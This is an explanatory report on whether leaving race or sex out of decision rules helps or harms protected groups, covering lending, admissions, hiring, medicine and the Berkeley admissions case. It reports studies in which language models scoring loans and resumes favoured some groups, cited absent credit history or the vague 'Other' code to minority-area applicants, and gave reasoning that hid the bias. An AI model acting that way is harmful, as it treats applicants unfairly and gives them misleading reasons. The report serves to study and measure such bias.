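Mistral denied minority-area and white-area applications at equal rates but gave different reasons for the denials. Lenders must give reasons when they refuse an application, and the models chose theirs from nine standard codes. When Mistral refused both versions of an application from a Hispanic area in New York, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the minority-area version and 2.56 for the white-area version. It used the code "Other" for 51.3 per cent of the minority-area versions and 7.7 per cent of the white-area ones. "Other" is harder for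 an applicant to dispute than a specific reason, such as debts. Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a model further trained for finance, cited poor credit history more often for minority areas, although the applications contained no credit history.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2024), stated each applicant's race and varied both race and credit score. Models from three leading firms recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. Instructing the model to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates.

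Agarwal and colleagues used much smaller models and wrapped the prompts in a chat format that most of the models had not been trained on, which may have weakened the instructions. Another possible reason is that "unbiased" clearly rules out using a stated race, while a model may treat a neighbourhood's make-up as ordinary financial information. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the instruction that explicitly named the neighbourhood data only halved Llama-3.1's gap.

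The gaps may also be larger than they would be at a real lender, because the applications lacked credit scores, savings and employment history, which left the models with little other information to use. The area's relative income changed along with its minority share. The researchers kept the two incomes close, but the remaining difference could explain a small part of the effect.

Deleting the neighbourhood fields would eliminate the gap in this experiment, because the two versions would then be identical. Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's systems already leave out location, but their recommendations still show a 9-point gap because real Black and white applicants differ in their finances as well as their addresses. An experiment that changes only the neighbourhood measures how the neighbourhood affects a model's output, but it cannot show how large the disparity between actual applicants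 would be.

### University admissions

Removing race had the opposite effect in admissions, where selective universities had used it to raise the chances of Black and Hispanic applicants. In June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the practice at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Evidence in the Harvard case included an estimate that ignoring race, with nothing else changed, would cut the Black share of admitted students from 14 to 6 per cent and the Hispanic share from 14 to 9 per cent.

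Lee, Harvey and colleagues (2024), in *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit*, removed race from a machine-learning model that ranks applicants to decide whose applications staff should read first. The top-ranked group then contained fewer applicants from underrepresented minorities, and its academic record was not meaningfully better. Removing race changed the rankings more than removing other information, such as the applicant's intended subject.

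They also found that much of any individual's ranking was luck. They trained the model repeatedly on different random samples of the same past applications, and at most 9 per cent of applicants ranked in the top fifth every time. A change in the make-up of the top group is therefore much easier to establish than the policy's effect on any one applicant.

The first classes chosen under the ruling entered in autumn 2024, and the universities' own figures show that the change in the Black share of the entering class varied widely. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it fell to 5 per cent, from an average of 13 per cent in the previous four classes. At Yale it stayed at 14 per cent. At Harvard it fell from 18 per cent in 2023 to 14 per cent in 2024 and 11.5 per cent in 2025. Princeton's figure barely changed in 2024, at about 9 per cent, but fell to 5 per cent in 2025.

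Harvard's fall was smaller than the estimate from the lawsuit, but the two are not directly comparable. The estimate held everything else constant, while universities could change how they recruited and could still consider what applicants wrote about their experience of race. It also covered admitted students, whereas the published figures cover those who enrolled. In addition, the share of Harvard students who declined to give their race doubled from 4 to 8 per cent in 2024, which is enough to shift a figure of 14 per cent by about a percentage point.

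These figures can't be used to test whether admission rates were equal, because they don't include the number of applicants from each group. A university could admit every group at the same rate and still have few Black students if few applied. The figures do show that the Black share fell at most of these universities compared with the previous policy.

### Hiring with language models

Employers often hide names to prevent bias. Whether that helps Black applicants depends on how the names would have affected the decisions of the employer or its software.

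Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested language models that score how closely a résumé matches a job description. They put names typical of different groups on the same résumés. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85.1 per cent of the tests. Removing names from the résumés such a system scores should help Black applicants.

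Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found the opposite bias when they asked newer chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which candidates to interview. An instruction to avoid bias worked well with a simple prompt. When they added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top tenth of candidates, the gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points. The models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, so hiding names would remove an advantage for Black applicants.

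*Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) reports an experiment in which the French public employment service hid applicants' names from recruiters at some firms but not others. Anonymity made minority candidates less likely to get an interview. The firms had volunteered for the programme, and apparently already tended to favour minority candidates. Anonymity might have helped at firms that discriminate against minority candidates, which would be less likely to volunteer.

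Hiding the name also only partly blinds language models, because they can often infer an applicant's group from the rest of the résumé, as tests in *Beyond the Name* showed. Karvonen and Marks found that a college affiliation was enough to make models favour one group, and that the models' written reasoning gave no sign of it.

Dialect can have a similar effect. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave language models matched texts in African American English and Standardized American English without mentioning the writers' race. The models assigned speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs. An employer who deletes names but lets a model read cover letters or interview transcripts leaves the dialect cue in place.

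Karvonen and Marks tried to remove race and gender inside the model instead of from the résumé. A language model represents what it reads as long lists of numbers called activations. By comparing the activations for résumés that differed only in race or gender, they found a direction in these numbers that tracked the difference. As the model read each new résumé, they set the activations' position along that direction to the same neutral value for every candidate.

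The researchers tested the edit on open models from the Gemma and Mistral families. It cut the gaps in interview rates to under 1 percentage point in most settings and under 2.5 in all, with little loss in the models' general abilities. It also worked when the only cue to race was the applicant's college, although the researchers had found the directions using much simpler examples. This is the clearest case in hiring where blindness nearly eliminated a measured gap.

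However, the gap the edit eliminated was between copies of the same résumé. Real applicants also differ in education and work history, and the edit does not change those differences. It also requires access to the model's activations, so an employer using a closed model such as GPT-4o would need the developer to apply it.

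## Can leaving race out harm the people it is meant to protect?

Karvonen and Marks wanted a language model to rate identical résumés alike, whatever the candidate's race. With patients, a rule that ignores race can harm a group it is meant to protect, though how much is harder to establish. Asian Americans have diabetes more often than white Americans of the same age and weight, so a doctor who goes by age and weight alone will test too few Asian Americans.

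### How one cut-off becomes two

Take everyone of a certain age and body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height). To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that three-quarters of them belong to a group in which 1 per cent have diabetes, and a quarter to a group in which 3 per cent do. A blind model cannot tell them apart, so its best estimate for all of them is the average:

0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 3% = 1.5%

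A risk score that leaves out race is correct on average for the two groups combined, but it is no longer calibrated within either group. It overstates risk for members of the larger group and understates it for members of the smaller one. If doctors test people with a score of 1.5 per cent or more, members of the larger group qualify at a true risk of 1 per cent, while members of the smaller group qualify only at 3 per cent.

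In a longer 2023 version of their paper, with three more co-authors, Corbett-Davies and Goel found nearly the same result in data from a national health survey of about 15,000 American adults aged 18 to 70. They set the cut-off at a risk of 1.5 per cent, above which earlier research suggested that people should be tested. When they estimated risk from age and BMI alone, patients at the cut-off had an actual risk of about 1 per cent if they were white and about 3 per cent if they were Asian. Under this rule, some white patients would take time off work for a test they hardly needed, while some Asian patients with a fairly high risk would go untested.

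Leaving race out also seems to reverse the disparity in testing. With race in the model, the 1.5 per cent cut-off would send 81 per cent of Asian adults and 69 per cent of white adults for a test. Cut-offs of 2.2 per cent for Asian adults and 1 per cent for white adults would bring both groups to 75 per cent. The blind rule in effect sets a stricter cut-off of 3 per cent for Asian adults, so it must test a smaller share of them than of white adults. Yet 11 per cent of the Asian adults had diabetes, compared with 9 per cent of the white adults.

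Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, gave a blind model ten more features, including waist size, income and whether close relatives had diabetes. The model still underestimated the risk of Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated that of white patients, so the extra features evidently could not substitute for race.

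### Who loses

Women who enter the criminal justice system reoffend less often than men with similar records. Corbett-Davies and Goel examined how this affects COMPAS scores in Broward County, which they describe as blind to gender. About 55 per cent of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with about 65 per cent of men with the same score. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five, and this two-point difference held across the range of scores.

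A judge who detained everyone with a score of seven or more would therefore jail women who were no riskier than men released with a score of five. If the score took gender into account, the judge could detain fewer people, especially women, without increasing crime.

Whether leaving race out harms people depends on whether their risk scores come out too high or too low, and on whether they want what a high score leads to. If the score is too low, a patient misses a useful medical test, but a borrower gets a cheaper loan, as Black customers did at the online lender that did not know their race.

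| Decision | Group | Blind estimate of risk | Result for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes test | Asian patients | Too low | Fewer get a test they need |
| Pretrial detention | Women | Too high | More wait in jail |
| Personal loan | Black borrowers | Too low | Lower prices |
| Personal loan | Women | Too high | Higher prices |

A blind score can also go wrong because one group's records are less reliable. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, tried to predict which of 77,836 adults, mostly patients of community health centres in the American South, would develop colorectal cancer within ten years. Having a relative with the disease is a known risk factor. Black participants developed the cancer slightly more often than white participants, but fewer reported an affected relative (5.9 per cent, against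 8.4 per cent) and more said they did not know whether they had one. Many probably had a family history that nobody had told them about.

A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by about 74 per cent for white participants but made no difference for Black participants. The blind model used one weight for everyone, an increase of about 26 per cent, so having no known family history lowered the predicted odds by the same proportion in both groups. Black people made up 69.1 per cent of the sample, but 66.1 per cent of the half with the highest predicted risk under the blind model and 74.4 per cent under a model that used race. The blind model therefore under-represented them in the high-risk half, although they had more cancer.

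Adding race partly made up for the gaps in the family histories. This works only if the outcome data are accurate. Zink and colleagues had cancer registries and death records, whereas models of reoffending usually rely on arrests alone.

### When no blind rule is the best one

Corbett-Davies and Goel prove a general version of the diabetes result. They call a decision rule optimal if it produces the greatest total benefit after subtracting costs, and they show that no blind rule is optimal under these conditions:

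- The best cut-off lies somewhere strictly between 0 and 100 per cent.
- Some people have risks around the cut-off, both by the blind estimate and by the estimate that uses everything.
- The protected attribute matters. Among people with the same blind estimate, the full estimate varies by at least some minimum amount.

Suppose two patients have the same age and BMI but differ in race, and their true risks are 1.2 and 1.8 per cent. With a cut-off of 1.5 per cent, the best decision is to test only the patient at 1.8. A blind rule has to treat them alike, so it either tests the patient below the cut-off unnecessarily or fails to test the one above it.

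The theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the costs and benefits, that these are the same for every patient with the same outcome, and that tests are not in short supply. It also ignores any harm from using race itself. Finally, it requires that race improve the prediction, but race will often improve it little or not at all. In Broward County, adding race to a risk score did not make it more accurate, so a race-blind score may lose almost no accuracy there, although a sex-blind score clearly loses some.

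Most importantly, the theorem establishes that there is a loss without putting any size on it.

### How large is the loss?

For diabetes screening, the harm from leaving race out seems to be surprisingly small. Coots and colleagues assumed that a test costs a person $100, including the inconvenience, and that detecting diabetes is worth $7,000. An untested patient with a true risk of 2 per cent then loses an expected $40 (2 per cent of $7,000, minus the $100). An untested patient with a risk of 20 per cent would lose $1,300, but no plausible race-blind model makes that mistake. Such a model misclassifies patients near the cut-off, who gain or lose little from the decision to test.

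Few patients are that close. The two models made the same recommendation for 84 per cent of Asian adults, 93 per cent of white adults, 96 per cent of Hispanic adults and 97 per cent of Black adults. On average, adding race was worth about $1.50 a person. It was worth $7.77 for Asian adults, $1.60 for white adults (who avoided some needless tests), and about 5 cents or less for Hispanic and Black adults.

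These averages include the large majority of people whose recommendation did not change. Dividing the Asian figure by the 16 per cent whose recommendation did change gives nearly $50 per person. That is still small compared with the value of detecting the disease, though the dollar figures depend on rough assumptions about what a test costs people.

*A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) found much the same for three other conditions. The researchers took risk calculators that doctors already use and averaged race out of them. One unit of benefit is the value of treating or screening one person who has or will get the disease. Net benefit subtracts the burden of treating or screening people who don't have the disease and won't get it.

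| Decision | Same advice with and without race | Net benefit of the blind model per 10,000 people | Extra from using race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statins for heart disease | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Drugs to prevent breast cancer | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Scans for lung cancer | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

No racial group gained more than 17 units per 10,000 from the use of race on any of the three. One weakness is that the researchers assumed the existing calculators were correct, though they may be wrong about race.

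Leaving race out does more harm when there isn't enough treatment for everyone who would benefit. The cut-off then rises far above the point where treatment is barely worthwhile, so each person wrongly passed over misses a valuable treatment. If only the quarter of people with the highest heart risk could have statins, Coots and colleagues estimate that using race would add about 80 units per 10,000 for Black patients to the 533 from the blind model. In the diabetes study, the gain to minority patients from using race was about ten times larger when the budget covered only the riskiest half of adults.

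### Many models, equally accurate

*Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (Höltgen and Oliver, 2025) argues that blindness can reduce disparities without meaningfully reducing accuracy. One dataset usually supports many models that are about equally accurate but disagree about individuals. This is called model multiplicity, and it comes from people near the cut-off. Suppose a tenth of applicants each have a 48 per cent chance of repaying a loan, and the lender approves anyone with at least 50. Approving that whole tenth would reduce the share of correct predictions by only 0.4 percentage points, because the lender would be right about 48 per cent of them instead of 52. But if most of them belong to one group, that group's approval rate would rise a lot.

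Adding a protected attribute can change the decision for many people near the threshold at once, particularly in logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The method adds a fixed bonus or penalty for each group to a person's score, then converts the score into a probability. Höltgen and Oliver give an example in which the same penalty lowers a 95 per cent chance to 90 per cent but a 68 per cent chance to 50. The penalty therefore makes little difference for most people but a large one for those near the decision threshold.

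They show this with census data from New York, predicting who earns at least $50,000 from education alone or from education and sex. When the model used both, it predicted a high income for women with at least a master's degree and men with at least an associate's degree, which was 21.2 per cent of women and 47.7 per cent of men. Using education alone, it predicted a high income for 44.9 per cent of women and 38.9 per cent of men, and its accuracy fell only from 70.0 to 69.9 per cent.

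In fuller tests on two sets of American census data and one of Swiss job seekers, removing the protected attribute never reduced accuracy by 1 per cent or more, and it cut the gap between groups by 15 to 80 per cent. The gap shrank by around 20 per cent for race in the census data and generally by more for sex.

Höltgen and Oliver examine an Austrian program for deciding which unemployed people get job training. Its designers deducted points from women for being women and deducted more for caring duties, which they counted only for women. As a result, 5 per cent of women and 3 per cent of men fell into the group whose prospects were supposedly too poor for training to be worthwhile. After legal and political controversy, Austria has not put the program into use. Höltgen and Oliver lacked the Austrian records, so they built a similar system from Swiss ones. With gender included, their stronger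 model put 8.3 per cent of women and 3.9 per cent of men in the excluded group. Without gender, the figures were 6.1 and 4.5 per cent, and the model ranked people almost exactly as well.

None of this contradicts the theorem, because a rule can fall slightly short of the optimum and still treat one group very differently. Höltgen and Oliver question whether the optimum means much in practice, because it assumes that each person has a true probability, which real models only approximate through a series of debatable choices.

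Near-equal accuracy supports blindness only if we also know whom the change helps. Zink and colleagues' two cancer models also ranked people almost equally well, but the blind one gave Black participants fewer high-risk places. Höltgen and Oliver judge fairness by statistical parity, which makes sense if everyone wants job training and women have been getting too little. By that measure alone, a blind diabetes rule might look like an improvement. They do not recommend blindness by default, and they say that some medical uses of race may be justified.

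### Taking race out of medicine

Even an accurate race-specific tool may do harm. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that such tools could encourage doctors and the public to believe in inherent differences between races. They attribute the differences in diabetes risk to a complicated mix of environment and genes that is only loosely correlated with race.

Such a belief was built into a formula used in kidney medicine. Doctors estimate how well the kidneys work from the level of creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and a higher estimate means healthier kidneys. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025) describes how the formula raised Black patients' estimates by about 16 per cent, on the assumption that Black Americans had more muscle and therefore more creatinine in their blood. An estimate of 18 became about 21, so Black patients with failing kidneys looked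 healthier than they were. They were diagnosed later and became eligible for a transplant later.

In 2021 kidney specialists introduced an equation for estimating kidney function that leaves out race. The change mattered most for transplants, because a patient who is not yet on dialysis starts building up waiting time only when the result falls to 20 or below. According to SRTR, the registry that analyses American transplant data, the national transplant network has required programmes since January 2023 to correct Black candidates' waiting times. If a candidate's old result was above 20 with the race adjustment but would have been 20 or below without it, the programme backdates the start of the wait.

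The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on a study of American transplants between January 2022 and June 2025. More than 21,000 Black candidates got waiting time back, with a median gain of 1.7 years. A typical wait is three to five years. Their transplant rate rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings straight after the change and then levelled off. UNOS (2024), which runs the transplant system, had already found that Black patients' share of kidney transplants was up by 1.8 percentage points, and their chance of a transplant within a year of joining the list by 3.2 points. Deaths on the waiting list fell for every group, so the new formula probably was not the cause.

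Many candidates gained nothing. At one centre, *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (2024) found 274 Black patients eligible for a correction, of whom 109 received one. Another 104 had no laboratory record from the right period, and patients whose doctors never ordered the blood test cannot prove what it would have shown.

The kidney results are the best evidence that dropping race from a formula can help Black patients, but they do not measure the effect of blindness alone. They also reflect a correction to the waiting list, open only to Black candidates, that was needed to undo the damage from the old race-based formula.

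The change is also incomplete. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) describes uneven adoption of the 2021 equation across health systems. In June, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a coalition of pharmacy organisations were still calling for a switch to race-free results in medication decisions.

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties have moved away from race-based tools. The American Heart Association has released PREVENT, a set of heart disease risk equations that leave out race. Coots and colleagues found that averaging race out of the older equations would underestimate Black patients' heart risk. They add that equations built from scratch with other factors that correlate with race may avoid some of that error.

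Doctors interpreting lung tests used to accept a lower capacity as normal in Black patients. Without that adjustment, more Black patients will count as having impaired lungs. This should help people who need a diagnosis, but it could hurt a patient with lung cancer if that result makes a surgeon reluctant to operate.

### What people think of blind algorithms

For *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, Nyarko, Goel and Sommers surveyed 1,009 Americans in 2020 about tools that estimate a defendant's risk before trial. Among respondents who received no further information, 90 per cent preferred a tool that ignored race to one that used it, and 65 per cent preferred a tool that ignored gender. Many said that using race would be immoral.

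Other participants first read a short passage in which some experts argued that police often arrest Black men for minor offences but let white men go. Three past arrests would then be weaker evidence that a Black defendant is dangerous, and a blind tool would overestimate the danger he poses. A matching passage explained why a gender-blind tool overestimates the danger from women. Among these readers, the average preference for blindness was no longer statistically distinguishable from indifference. The passage had a similar effect on 209 computer scientists and 249 practising lawyers.

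The researchers also gave some people invented figures for how many Black and white defendants would be released under each tool. Support for the race-specific tool rose with the number of Black defendants it would release. They conclude that many people value blindness because they expect it to protect disadvantaged groups, and give it up when they learn that it might not.

The experiment cannot show how firm either opinion is, because each participant read only one side of the argument. The 90 per cent figure also rests on only about 60 people, because the researchers split the sample into so many groups. The experiment does show fairly clearly that people's first answer to the question is not a settled principle.

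Job applicants also like blindness, according to Northeastern University's *Job applicants perceive AI-powered hiring process as more fair*. It describes an experiment in which Yakov Bart, Lily Morse and Mike Teodorescu told people about different ways a company might make its hiring software fair. Participants rated the blind software as the fairest, thought better of the company and were keener to apply. They did not respond this way to software that equalised interview rates across groups, or to software that did so only among equally qualified applicants, which is close to conditional statistical parity. Women and non-binary people accounted for most of the effect, which was not significant for men.

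Participants in the blind condition read that ignoring these characteristics ensures equal treatment, but nobody told them that the software could still select one group for interviews far less often. An employer can reasonably conclude that promising blindness attracts applicants, but the experiment did not test whether applicants would still call the process fair after seeing its results.

### When blindness is a reasonable choice

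Leaving race out is easiest to defend when race adds almost nothing to the prediction, as in Broward County. It is also defensible when using race would change only a few close decisions. For Black and Hispanic adults in the diabetes study, using race was worth about 5 cents per person, and even a slight loss of trust in doctors would outweigh that. Leaving race out would harm Asian adults more, so a clinic with many Asian patients might reasonably choose to use it.

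Höltgen and Oliver think that anyone who uses a protected attribute should have a clear and well-founded reason, and the muscle theory behind the kidney formula's race adjustment falls well short of that.

Ignoring a trait such as race or sex is much harder to defend when doing so overstates a disadvantaged group's risk and the decision is a punishment. For example, COMPAS scores that ignore sex overstate women's risk of reoffending. Ignoring the trait is also much harder to defend when a treatment is scarce, because a small error in the score can decide who gets it.

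An organisation can check which of these situations it is in. Höltgen and Oliver suggest building the model with and without the protected attribute where possible. Coots and colleagues would then look at who gets a different decision and what those people gain or lose. Both steps require data on race, so a lender or hospital that wants to justify a blind rule still has to collect that data.

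## How does conditioning on legitimate factors change the test?

In autumn 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44 per cent of the men who applied for graduate study and 35 per cent of the women. With 8,442 male and 4,321 female applicants, chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large. According to *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, an associate dean feared a lawsuit. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and J. W. O'Connell then looked for the departments responsible. In a 1975 *Science* article, they reported a small bias in favour of women when they compared men and women within departments.

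### Berkeley's departments

Women tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants, while men tended to apply to departments that admitted most. Zeitler, in *Causality, AI and Ethics*, quotes Bickel and his co-authors' comparison to same-sized fish swimming towards a net with two mesh sizes. If the females swim at the fine mesh and the males at the coarse one, mostly males get through, even though either mesh is equally easy for both sexes to pass through. XYZ Homework's *The cautionary tale of Simpson's paradox* redraws the original chart of 85 departments. The fitted admission rate falls from about 57 per cent in departments with hardly any female applicants to about 14 per cent in those where women made up 80 per cent of applicants.

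*Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, an extract from a statistics textbook by Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), gives figures for the six largest departments, which together had over a third of all applicants.

| Department | Share of male applicants | Men admitted | Share of female applicants | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31% | 62% | 6% | 82% |
| B | 21% | 63% | 1% | 68% |
| C | 12% | 37% | 32% | 34% |
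| D | 15% | 33% | 20% | 35% |
| E | 7% | 28% | 21% | 24% |
| F | 14% | 6% | 19% | 7% |
| All six | 100% | 45% | 100% | 30% |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments and were 3 or 4 percentage points behind in the other two. But just over half of the men applied to departments A or B, the two easiest to get into, compared with 7 per cent of the women. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the total shrinks or reverses within the groups that make it up.

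Freedman and colleagues averaged the departments' admission rates for men and for women, weighting each department by its share of the 4,526 applicants. On that basis Berkeley would have admitted 39 per cent of men and 43 per cent of women. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* instead compares women's share of admitted applicants with their share of rejected applicants. Across these six departments combined, women were 32 per cent of those admitted and 46 per cent of those rejected. Averaging the shares within each department, weighted by department size, gives 42 per cent of those admitted and 40 per cent of those rejected.

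The same work attributes the differences within departments to chance, which is reasonable for five of the departments. But department A had 108 female applicants, and its 20-point gap is about four times the standard error. Nearly all of the women's 4-point advantage in the reweighted figures comes from that department.

This doesn't prove that department A favoured women, since perhaps only women with very strong records applied there. Equal admission rates within a department mean equal treatment only if the men and women who applied were about equally qualified, and these figures don't include qualifications.

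*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) uses a causal test that builds on inequalities Judea Pearl published in 1995. The data must satisfy these inequalities if sex affects admission only through the choice of department, even when an unrecorded factor, such as preparation, affects both that choice and the decision. For each department, the test takes the share of all male applicants who both applied there and were admitted, calculates the same share for women, and keeps the larger. It then does the same for those who applied there and were rejected. If sex has no direct effect, the two numbers cannot add up to more than 1. In the six departments above, the largest sum is about 0.32. The data are therefore compatible with sex having no direct effect, but the sums are so far below the limit that the test could miss quite serious discrimination.

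### From every difference to none

Comparing 44 with 35 per cent tests statistical parity. Comparing the rates department by department tests conditional statistical parity, with department as the only legitimate factor. Both tests examine the same university decisions and differ only in the factors they condition on.

If the test conditions on no legitimate factors, every difference between groups counts against the rule. Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, think this is often too crude. They cite the American Civil Liberties Union's figure that a Black adult in Washington State was 2.8 times as likely as a white adult to face a misdemeanour cannabis charge. They argue that this ratio alone does not show discrimination, because the groups might use cannabis at different rates. That is correct, but if both groups use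 cannabis at about the same rate, conditioning on use would barely change the ratio.

At the other extreme, if the list of legitimate factors includes every feature in the file, any blind rule passes automatically. In practice, the test stops being informative well before that. Žliobaitė and colleagues point out that as the list grows, two people are less likely to match on everything in it, and a person who matches nobody cannot be compared with anyone. Few defendants in Broward County are likely to have given identical answers to all 137 COMPAS questions.

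A single factor can empty the test if it is a good enough proxy. Car insurers have long charged drivers in mostly minority neighbourhoods more, and Ritov and colleagues observe that the test is vacuous once postcode is on the list. (Who gets to put it there is a separate problem.)

However, adding factors doesn't always make the test easier to pass. A rule can treat one group worse in some strata and better in others, so that the differences cancel out overall. It then satisfies statistical parity but fails conditional statistical parity. Ritov and colleagues say such cancelling is rare in practice.

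When a test compares groups within many strata, a few strata will show a gap by chance. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* recommends one summary figure across all strata, unless there was reason to suspect a particular stratum before anyone saw the data. It also recommends reporting the size of the gap as well as its statistical significance, because even a trivial gap is statistically significant in a system that handles millions of people.

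### Blind rules that fail, and rules that use race and pass

A rule that uses only the legitimate factors is blind and satisfies conditional statistical parity, as in the earlier example of detention based on prior convictions alone. A rule that uses anything else can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other.

The same two groups of 1,000 defendants are split 600/300/100 and 300/400/300 across the three levels of prior convictions. The rule now also depends on whether a defendant lives in a particular part of the city, where most of Group 2 and a minority of Group 1 live.

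| Prior convictions | Rate if living outside the area | Rate if living inside | Group 1: share inside | Group 1 detained | Group 2: share inside | Group 2 detained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 10% | 25% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| 1–2 | 10% | 30% | 30% | 16% | 80% | 26% |
| 3 or more | 30% | 70% | 50% | 50% | 90% | 66% |
| All | | | | 12.2% | | 32.6% |

The rule is blind because two people with the same convictions and address face the same rate regardless of group, but it fails the conditional test in every row.

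A rule can also use race openly and still pass the test. Suppose a court groups defendants into strata by number of convictions, then ranks each racial group separately by risk within each stratum and detains the riskiest fifth of each group. This rule passes because it detains 20 per cent of both groups in every stratum. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* proves that any decisions that satisfy conditional parity could have been made this way, by taking the same share from each group within a stratum.

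The test does not require the court to choose carefully whom it detains. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) lists conditional statistical parity among the measures that permit laziness, meaning careful selection in one group and random selection in the other. A court could detain the riskiest fifth of Group 1 and a random fifth of Group 2 and still pass.

| Rule | Blind? | Passes, with convictions as the legitimate factor? |
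|---|---|---|
| Convictions alone | Yes | Yes |
| Convictions and neighbourhood, as above | Yes | No |
| Riskiest fifth of each racial group at each level of convictions | No | Yes |
| Three or more convictions for Group 1, one or more for Group 2 | No | No |

### When equal rates within strata narrow the gap

The blind rule that uses neighbourhood detains 448 of the 2,000 defendants. One way to make it satisfy conditional statistical parity is to keep the number it detains at each level of convictions, but detain both groups at that level's overall rate, called the pooled rate.

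| Prior convictions | Group 1 before | Group 2 before | Both groups after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 8% | 5.3% |
| 1–2 | 16% | 26% | 21.7% |
| 3 or more | 50% | 66% | 62.0% |
| Overall | 12.2% | 32.6% | Group 1: 15.9%; Group 2: 28.9% |

The gap falls from 20.4 points to 13.0. The same number of people are in jail as before, but 37 more are from Group 1 and 37 fewer are from Group 2.

The remaining 13 points are a composition gap. Group 2 has three times as many people with three or more convictions, and the rule detains 62 per cent of everyone at that level. Further equalising detention rates within the strata cannot reduce this gap.

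### When they widen it

Now suppose the rule is more lenient towards Group 2 at every level, so that the overall detention rates are almost equal.

| Prior convictions | Group 1 before | Group 2 before | Both groups after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0% | 3.3% |
| 1–2 | 25% | 10% | 16.4% |
| 3 or more | 75% | 50% | 56.3% |
| Overall | 18.0% | 19.0% | Group 1: 12.6%; Group 2: 24.4% |

Equalising the strata turns a 1-point gap into one of nearly 12 points, and sends about 54 more people from Group 2 to jail.

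A judge might have had a good reason for the original pattern. Uneven policing can make the same record weaker evidence of danger in one group, the argument Nyarko and colleagues put to people in their survey. A blind rule could also produce the pattern if, for instance, it counted age and Group 2's defendants were older at each level of convictions. Equalising would then mean jailing some older people from Group 2 in place of younger, more dangerous people from Group 1.

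Equalising treatment among people with the same record generally narrows the overall gap between groups if the group with longer records was being treated more harshly, and usually widens it if that group was being treated more leniently.

At Berkeley, men mostly applied to departments that were easier to get into, and women were admitted at slightly higher rates than men in the same department. If each of the six departments had admitted both sexes at its own overall rate, women would have lost that advantage, and the total gap in favour of men would have widened slightly, from 14.2 to 15.5 percentage points.

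### Splitting a gap into two parts

In a 2011 paper, Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders calculate how much of a gap is acceptable at an imaginary university with 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants and two programmes. Most women apply for medicine, which is harder to get into, and most men apply for computer science.

| | Women, medicine | Men, medicine | Women, computer science | Men, computer science |
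|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Accepted | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% |

The university accepts 41 per cent of men and 19 per cent of women, a gap of 22 points. Some of that comes from where people applied and some from the 10-point difference inside each programme. To separate the two, one needs to know what each programme's acceptance rate would have been if it had treated the sexes equally. Žliobaitė and colleagues use the simple average of the two rates, which is 20 per cent for medicine and 40 for computer science:

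r(l) = ½ × (rate for men in l + rate for women in l)

Explainable part = Σ [Pr(L = l | men) − Pr(L = l | women)] × r(l)

At those rates the university would accept 36 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women, so the explainable part of the gap is 12 points. They call the other 10 points "bad" discrimination. Kamiran and Žliobaitė call it "illegal" in *Explainable and Non-explainable Discrimination in Classification* (2013).

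The simple average follows from the assumed model of discrimination, in which an admissions officer scores each candidate on merit, adds a fixed bonus for men, subtracts the same amount for women, and compares the result with a cut-off. The bias changes the decision only for people near the cut-off. If men and women are equally capable within each programme, the share of men who get in because of the bias is about the same as the share of women it keeps out, so the fair admission rate lies about halfway between the men's and women's rates.

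They considered but rejected the pooled rates of 17 per cent for medicine and 43 for computer science. The medicine rate is below 20 because four in five applicants to medicine are women and the officers were marking women down. Using the pooled rates would make the programme that women prefer look more selective than it is, so women would still be discriminated against, but through their choice of programme instead of their sex. The explainable part would also rise from 12 points to 15.6.

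Applied to the blind rule that uses neighbourhood, the choice of rate gives four different answers for the same 20.4-point gap:

| Rate that counts as fair for both groups | Composition gap | Within-stratum gap |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1's | 10.4 | 10.0 |
| Simple average | 11.9 | 8.5 |
| Pooled | 13.0 | 7.4 |
| Group 2's | 13.4 | 7.0 |

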